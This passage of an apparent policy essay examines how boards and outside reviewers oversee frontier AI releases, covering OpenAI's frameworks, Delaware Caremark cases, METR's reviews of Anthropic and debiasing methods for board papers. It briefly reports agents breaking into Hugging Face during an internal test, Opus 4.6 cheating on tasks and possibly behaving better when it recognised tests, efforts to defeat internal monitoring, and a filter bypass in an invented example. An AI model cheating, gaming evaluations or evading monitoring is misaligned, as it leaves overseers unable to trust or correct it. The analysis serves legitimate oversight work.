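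Annual audits in Illinois should make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows a procedure. But if auditors test only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. At least one developer has supported such rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal law codify the California, New York and Illinois measures.

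### Does OpenAI promise regulators less than it promises the public?

Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for these laws, a "watered-down version" of the older *Preparedness Framework*. Besides the missing promise to stop development at a Critical threshold, the group objected to three differences:

- The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on tests of models and safeguards. Under the newer document, the company "may solicit and obtain" their input.
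- The older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer one does not assign it that responsibility.
- The older framework covers models that only employees use. The newer one applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released.

The last difference is probably the most important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a document about released models would have left out much of what went wrong. It would still have covered some of it, because OpenAI includes some internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

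The criticism about outside testing is weaker than it looks. The *Preparedness Framework* promises such work only when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, so both documents leave the choice to the company. The new framework is also broader in covering harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and more ways to lose control of a model, although OpenAI describes much of its work on manipulation and loss of control as exploratory.

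OpenAI does not appear to have answered the group directly. In May, four months before the criticism, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it also confirms the critics' main concern that a regulator will find it hardest to enforce the promises that go beyond the law.

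OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the regulatory framework and decide which are necessary. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The committee can object to a change, but its approval is not explicitly required.

### What directors have a duty to find out

Company law adds a different kind of pressure, because directors can be liable for failing to oversee serious risks. Most large American companies, including OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

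*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had to recall all its products. According to the shareholder's complaint, government inspectors had found unsanitary conditions at its plants for years, and its own tests had repeatedly detected listeria. Managers knew about these results. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

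Blue Bell's board minutes from before the outbreak contained one reference to food safety, a manager's 2014 report that a recent sanitation audit "went well". The directors therefore heard about an outside audit but not about the other evidence, which suggested the opposite.

Delaware's Supreme Court revived the case after a lower court had dismissed it. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try in good faith to monitor it themselves. It did not accept managers' compliance with food regulations as a substitute. The case later settled for $60 million.

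The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software forced their noses down. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Safety complaints from employees had no established route to the directors. Managers tended to report to the board on production schedules and business.

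After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing's chief executive assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. According to the allegations as the court described them, the board treated the crash largely as a public relations problem and did not start its own safety inquiry. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the plaintiffs to proceed with both claims against the directors, that they had no system for overseeing safety and that they ignored the warning the crash gave them. She also noted that a leading director later exaggerated to journalists how quickly and closely the board had responded, which suggested that he knew what it should have done. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

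Neither case went to trial. The courts ruled at an early stage, when they had to assume that the shareholders' well-supported allegations were true, so they did not find that any director had broken the law. To win at trial, shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in the original *Caremark* case called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

A case about the software company SolarWinds shows how much poor oversight the courts will tolerate. Hackers used the company's product to break into government agencies and businesses in 2020. Shareholders alleged that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not raised the subject with the full board in roughly the two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The committee had received a briefing, and the judge did not consider weak reporting alone to be bad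 faith.

A shareholder who sued an AI developer would probably meet the same obstacle. OpenAI has a safety committee and a written process, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that its directors never tried to set up a system. The directors also could not have consciously ignored the sighting of the agents' message board in May 2026 if nobody told them about it. The doctrine gives boards a strong reason to set up a way for bad news to reach them, but only a weak reason to check what they are told. People harmed by a model cannot use the doctrine either, because the claim belongs to the company.

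California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Boeing's board had no such channel.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR read some of its risk reports in more detail than the public can. METR's first review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Two reviews from 2026 show more fully what a well-informed outsider can change.

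The earlier one concerned sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw the report with its five redactions removed, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. The reviewers thought the redactions were broadly justified, though they believed the company could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

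METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The model might have recognised some of the tests as tests and behaved better in them, a possibility Anthropic had not studied in depth. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it had not checked both models in the same way.

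METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR returned to this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by which time readers could compare three accounts of the same answers.

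| Account | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Employees' first answers | 11 thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible |
| Anthropic's summary in the sabotage report | None of the 16 believed it |
| METR's more accurate summary | After follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered |

Anthropic said that the five employees who first gave worrying answers had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic had selectively followed up with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 might have misread the question too, and given answers that understated the risk.

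The questionnaire could also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that it was a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher safety level. The label above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1%.

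METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Those months of public use came after the launch decision, so they could not have informed it. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than it supports the original report's argument for it.

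METR's comments changed the reports. Anthropic revised the sabotage report in under three weeks, and METR (2026) then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. Each time, METR published reviews of both the original and revised texts and advised readers to start with the original, so they could still see what had been wrong.

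There is no evidence that either review changed a decision about the model. METR began both after Opus 4.6 was publicly released, and it assessed how well particular claims about risk were supported, a narrower question than whether to release the model. METR's review of automated research did not cover Anthropic's separate section on weighing risks against benefits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review but did not, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor point.

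In other reviews, METR does more than read an argument. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, carried out with Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. Such work can reveal a danger that the company did not know about and so could not have described in a report.

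A developer can also change the question between one report and the next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give some attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a reviewer who checks only the current threshold will find that the model does not meet it, even though it might have met the old one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so.

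### The pledges of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also covers oversight by a board committee.

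Anthropic has gone further in its agreement with METR than in its others, and further than OpenAI has in the terms made public so far.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | The internal material that each assessment needs |
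| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow topics, and in Apollo's case a list of approved employees to talk to |
| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | For Apollo, redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

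OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each assessor has its own subject. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests after training. Goodfire will help analyse models during training. Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a consultant, though it will also publish findings.

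Critics focused on the assessors' limited access to information inside OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with doubts about a launch might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

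OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can also publish what it learns in informal conversations if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know where a gap is.

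thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge. Both positions are compatible. An assessor with limited access to one training run could satisfy an agreement to use an outside evaluator, and still see much less than an employee does.

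Neither company has resolved who should choose and pay its outside reviewers. Both choose their own, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field still needs a workable way to fund itself. METR has planned to avoid part of the problem by relying on donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million.

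Less is publicly known about how the companies are carrying out the accord's provision on board committees. An evaluator's findings could reach such a committee directly, or management could summarise them first. Blue Bell's directors heard about their auditor's work through management's summaries.

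## Which safeguards make a slanted presentation harder?

A board can make slanted papers harder to write or its own members harder to sway. Psychologists have run experiments on several exercises and forms of debate meant to make people harder to sway. Most measures that make slanted papers harder to write, such as internal audit, come from older industries, and the case for applying them to AI releases rests on argument and experience.

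### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than instructing them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The prompts were either direct instructions or materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

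A director who reads that a model passed a test can ask herself whether she would have trusted the same test if the model had failed it. Asking this takes a minute and helps counter both flattering wording and one-sided evidence. It does little to reveal results the writer left out, because the director doesn't know what is missing.

Listing counterarguments also helps with numbers. People's estimates tend to move towards the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by such a figure after listing arguments against it. If managers propose two weeks of extra testing, each director could write down why two weeks might be wrong before anyone suggests another number.

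Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative outcome, not just the exact opposite, leads people to imagine several, and tested the idea in three experiments. If they are right, a third or fourth option in a board paper can improve directors' judgement even when they don't choose it, provided they find it plausible. By the same reasoning, the two plans for Afghanistan that everyone apparently thought infeasible would have done little to improve Obama's judgement.

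A writer can word a risk both ways, saying that the filters stopped 980 of 1,000 attempts and that 20 got through. This adds a few words and keeps the writer from choosing only the more convenient wording. The best-known framing experiments gave each group only one wording, so they are much better evidence that wording affects choices than that giving both wordings helps. Giving both also doesn't correct for a weak test. If the testers were unskilled, both figures are weak evidence of how the filters would perform against a skilled attacker.

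### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein described in a business magazine, a team assumes its plan has already failed and works out why. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager. For a model release, the chair might say that six months have passed and attackers have used the model to shut down a hospital network.

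The premortem mainly counters the withholding of information. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) wanted to make it safe for knowledgeable people to voice doubts during a project's planning stage. In one of his examples, a previously silent team member pointed out that a military program would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

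Klein cited a single study in support of the premortem, and described it too favourably. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had definitely happened. Klein wrote that imagining this improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers never assessed the quality of the reasons, and calls the academic literature thin.

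Later experiments fairly consistently found that premortems lower people's confidence in a plan. Collins describes a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. Imagining failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's weaknesses did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working alone or in groups made no significant difference.

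Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A premortem could make a board unduly nervous about a good release.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also reviews. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior academics rated the answers. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at finding the severe, hard-to-predict problems that planners had missed in the real case on which the exercise was based.

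Finding a risk does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own success at health goals and word puzzles. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but the people who did them blamed more of their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results.

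Managers might similarly blame a future incident on a brilliant attacker rather than a test they skipped. The chair could ask everyone to name at least one cause the company could prevent, although these studies did not test that remedy.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to criticise a proposal, whatever they privately think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better judgements when they had heard from a devil's advocate, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). A board meeting is most like the comparison groups that simply receive expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier studies had found devil's advocacy better than such advice.

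They report the same about dialectical inquiry, in which a critic builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions instead of only attacking the first plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the two methods in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans.

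Sincere dissenters seem to be more useful than people assigned to play devil's advocate. An extract in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of sincerity. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case, and the researchers had scripted all the other members' arguments. Some participants believed that a dissenter really wanted a high award, while others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She made the same arguments to both groups, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from whether they thought she was sincere.

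In one study, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with her assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates.

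Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared two ways to prevent this in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Having members who really disagreed worked better than assigning a devil's advocate.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than none but still worse than a sincere one. A board that wants a written case against release should therefore look first for an employee who believes the release is a mistake, and assign someone else only if it finds nobody. OpenAI's proposed dissent reports would work better if their authors were chosen the same way.

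Writing out the opposing case may make up for some of the missing sincerity. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes an investment firm whose staff decide to buy a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and answer questions about it. The interviewee thinks this comes close to real dissent because the writer has to take the opposing view seriously. The evidence is one firm's practice rather than a controlled test. Using a skilled person's time this way is probably worthwhile for a major release but not for a minor update.

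### Internal audit

An internal audit function might give directors information that nobody in the room has, which none of these exercises does. This is a team inside a company that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies need one because part-time directors depend on executives, who may tell them only what they think the directors want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

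Schuett suggests that auditors could examine how staff decide which tests to run, challenge biased interpretations of the results, and use interviews and documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Auditors could also compare a sample of claims in past board papers with the original test records. This would counter selective evidence and misstatements, and give managers who expected the check a reason to write more carefully.

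Auditors could also receive complaints from employees. They are independent of management but work inside the company, so an engineer could describe a confidential problem to them without leaking it. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, this option might reassure employees who are unsure whom they may talk to.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. These studies are weaker evidence than experiments, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He accepts that executives can find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit could have added weeks or months to that work by finding flaws in its methods. At the time of writing, he found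 no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function.

An audit can cover a model, the systems around it (such as monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that auditing a model gives the most direct information about its dangers but is expensive, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. Auditing how the company makes decisions is cheaper, and the findings stay useful for longer. They put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a company that audited one model a year would miss about two releases in three, whereas a check on how managers write board papers would apply to all of them.

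Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk processes work and report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies decide who does this. An outside firm would be more independent, but giving it access to technical secrets creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists.

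### Other measures without experimental support

Auditors mostly judge procedures, so directors may also want their own analysts to help them assess a particular model. The board would need to control the analysts' pay and promotion, since analysts whose careers depend on management have a reason to agree with it. Two or three analysts could read the raw results and draft an option that management had left out, which would weaken management's control of the agenda. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no publicly known staff of this kind.

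If the board had a budget, it could also commission tests itself. The directors would then choose the question and the tester, so managers could not pick a lenient test. American law has a similar rule for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of directors, not management, must appoint and oversee a listed company's outside auditor. The analogy is imperfect because AI testers are still developing the kind of agreed standards that accountants already have.

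Private meetings with safety staff let directors hear a doubt before several layers of managers have summarized it. Thiokol's engineers, who stayed silent at the end of the call before the Challenger launch with their managers beside them, might have spoken up in private. These meetings should be routine, because an employee who has to request one reveals that she has a complaint. However, employees can be as selective as managers in what they tell directors.

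Written dissent preserves a minority view that a summary such as "Thiokol recommends launching" would leave out. A company that kept every objection, including those to releases that went well, could eventually work out how often objections are right. But lawyers may later obtain the record, so some employees will leave out some of their concerns, and others will object to everything to protect themselves.

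If a company sets its thresholds before the results arrive, it is harder to adjust them so that a model passes. Medical researchers register a trial's main measure of success before it starts for the same reason. AI tests go out of date quickly, so a company will sometimes have good reason to change a threshold. It could then report the result against both the old and the new one, so that directors could see whether the change had turned a failure into a pass.

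### A one-page board paper

A standard form can build several of these measures into an ordinary meeting. The example below uses invented figures and returns to the invented model that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

| Line | Entry | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the model, to whom and when. Management recommends option B | Presenting a decision as a routine update |
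| Author | The head of product, who is responsible for the launch date. The safety team checked the figures | Hiding the writer's stake in the outcome |
| Options | A: general release now. B: a three-month trial with 200 vetted customers, then general release. C: an eight-week delay for more tests, then general release. Staff rejected publishing the model's weights because nobody could undo it | Leaving out the middle course, or adding an absurd option to make another look moderate |
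| Default | If the board approves none of these, the model stays unreleased and the question returns in two weeks | Treating silence as consent, or making refusal look like an endless halt |
| Tests run | Every test started: 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help (980 failed, 20 succeeded) and 50 staged cases of misuse (staff found 48 within an hour and missed two). Both results met limits set before testing: 25 successes and three misses | Reporting only the passes, choosing the kinder wording, or moving the bar |
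| Tests not run | Harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts (two weeks). Theft of the model by an employee (six weeks) | Letting directors assume that an untested danger is a small one |
| Strongest objection | "I got past the filters in 19 of 20 tries last week. We blocked my wording, not my method. I would not give this to any outsider until we know that monitoring catches it." (Security engineer) | Softening a warning by summarising it |
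| What would change the recommendation | The team will test 50 split requests at the start of the trial. If monitoring misses more than ten, management will stop the trial and recommend C | Explaining away bad news after it arrives |

The paper then compares all three options on the same measures over the next 12 months, so the writer can't describe one option by its risk and another by its cost.

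| | A: general release | B: trial first | C: delay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $2 billion attack, best estimate | 2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Plausible range | 1% to 4% | 0.5% to 2.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Expected loss from an attack | $40 million | $22 million | $24 million |
| Income the company gives up | None | $6 million | $8 million |
| Harm that defenders could have prevented with earlier access | None | $4 million | $12 million |
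| Total expected cost | $40 million | $32 million | $44 million |
| Can the company reverse it? | Only partly | More easily during the trial | Yes, except for the lost time |

The trial has the lowest expected cost, but the ranges overlap heavily, so directors can see that the recommendation depends on a judgement about how much each option reduces the risk. Before counting attacks, the trial costs $10 million more than general release, and the delay costs $10 million more than the trial. Half a percentage point of a $2 billion loss is $10 million, so each step is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least half a point. By the best estimates, moving from general release to the trial meets that threshold, but moving from the trial to the delay does not.

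A paper that follows this form can still omit options. A careful director might notice that the test of split requests takes only two weeks and ask why the company can't run it before the trial instead of during it. The paper leaves out that option, which may well be the best one. But the director can find it only because the paper lists the tests that nobody ran and how long each would take.

A dishonest writer could still fill in every line falsely, but this would be riskier than leaving something out of an ordinary paper. An omission is easy to excuse, whereas a false entry under "every test started" is a plain misstatement that an auditor can check. We do not know whether directors would decide better with a form like this. A company could test this by giving half of its directors the form and the other half its usual paper for the same past release.

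### When safeguards backfire

More documentation can make problems harder to see, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which directors tire of receiving many uncoordinated reports from different checkers, while gaps between the reports go unnoticed. He recommends that the checkers use the same terms and submit joint reports where they can. A page limit also helps, but it gives the writer a reason to leave things out, so the full list of tests belongs in an annex that someone else has checked.

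A board that acts like an opponent may learn less, because managers have reasons to confide less in a strict monitor. Open conflict can make this worse. Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes* describes an analysis of 78 papers in which more disagreement among senior managers about their company's goals was associated with worse decisions and weaker performance. The researchers suggest this happens because relationships break down and managers who disagree share less of what they know.

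That finding need not contradict the experiments in favour of sincere dissent, because the two concern different situations. The managers were arguing about their company's direction and had to keep working together afterwards, while participants in an experiment usually argue about a single problem and then part ways. A board could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance how much risk it will accept, so that when a release comes up, people argue about whether the model meets that standard rather than about the company's purpose.

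Part-time directors cannot check everything, but spot checks can catch misleading claims. If a paper makes 20 factual claims and two are misleading, a director who picks five at random and asks for the original records has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the misleading claims. If the same manager writes four such papers and the director checks each one this way, the chance of catching at least one misleading claim rises to 91%, assuming that the records reveal the problem. Directors can reserve slower measures, such as a commissioned test or a written case against release, for models that could cause severe harm or that the company could not easily withdraw.

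Delay deserves the same scrutiny as release. If the invented paper had counted only attacks, C would have looked much better than A, at $24 million against $40 million. Adding the lost income and the harm that defenders would have prevented makes C the most expensive option. A safety team can slant a paper by leaving out those costs, just as a product team can by leaving out the risk. The company can estimate its lost income fairly well, but the figure for the harm that defenders would have prevented is mostly a guess, and managers who want to launch have a reason to guess high.

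The safeguards also cause delay. A two-week test before every release would take up about an eighth of a 110-day cycle unless it ran alongside other work. Before commissioning one, the directors should ask which result would change their decision, and skip the test if they would release the model whatever it found.
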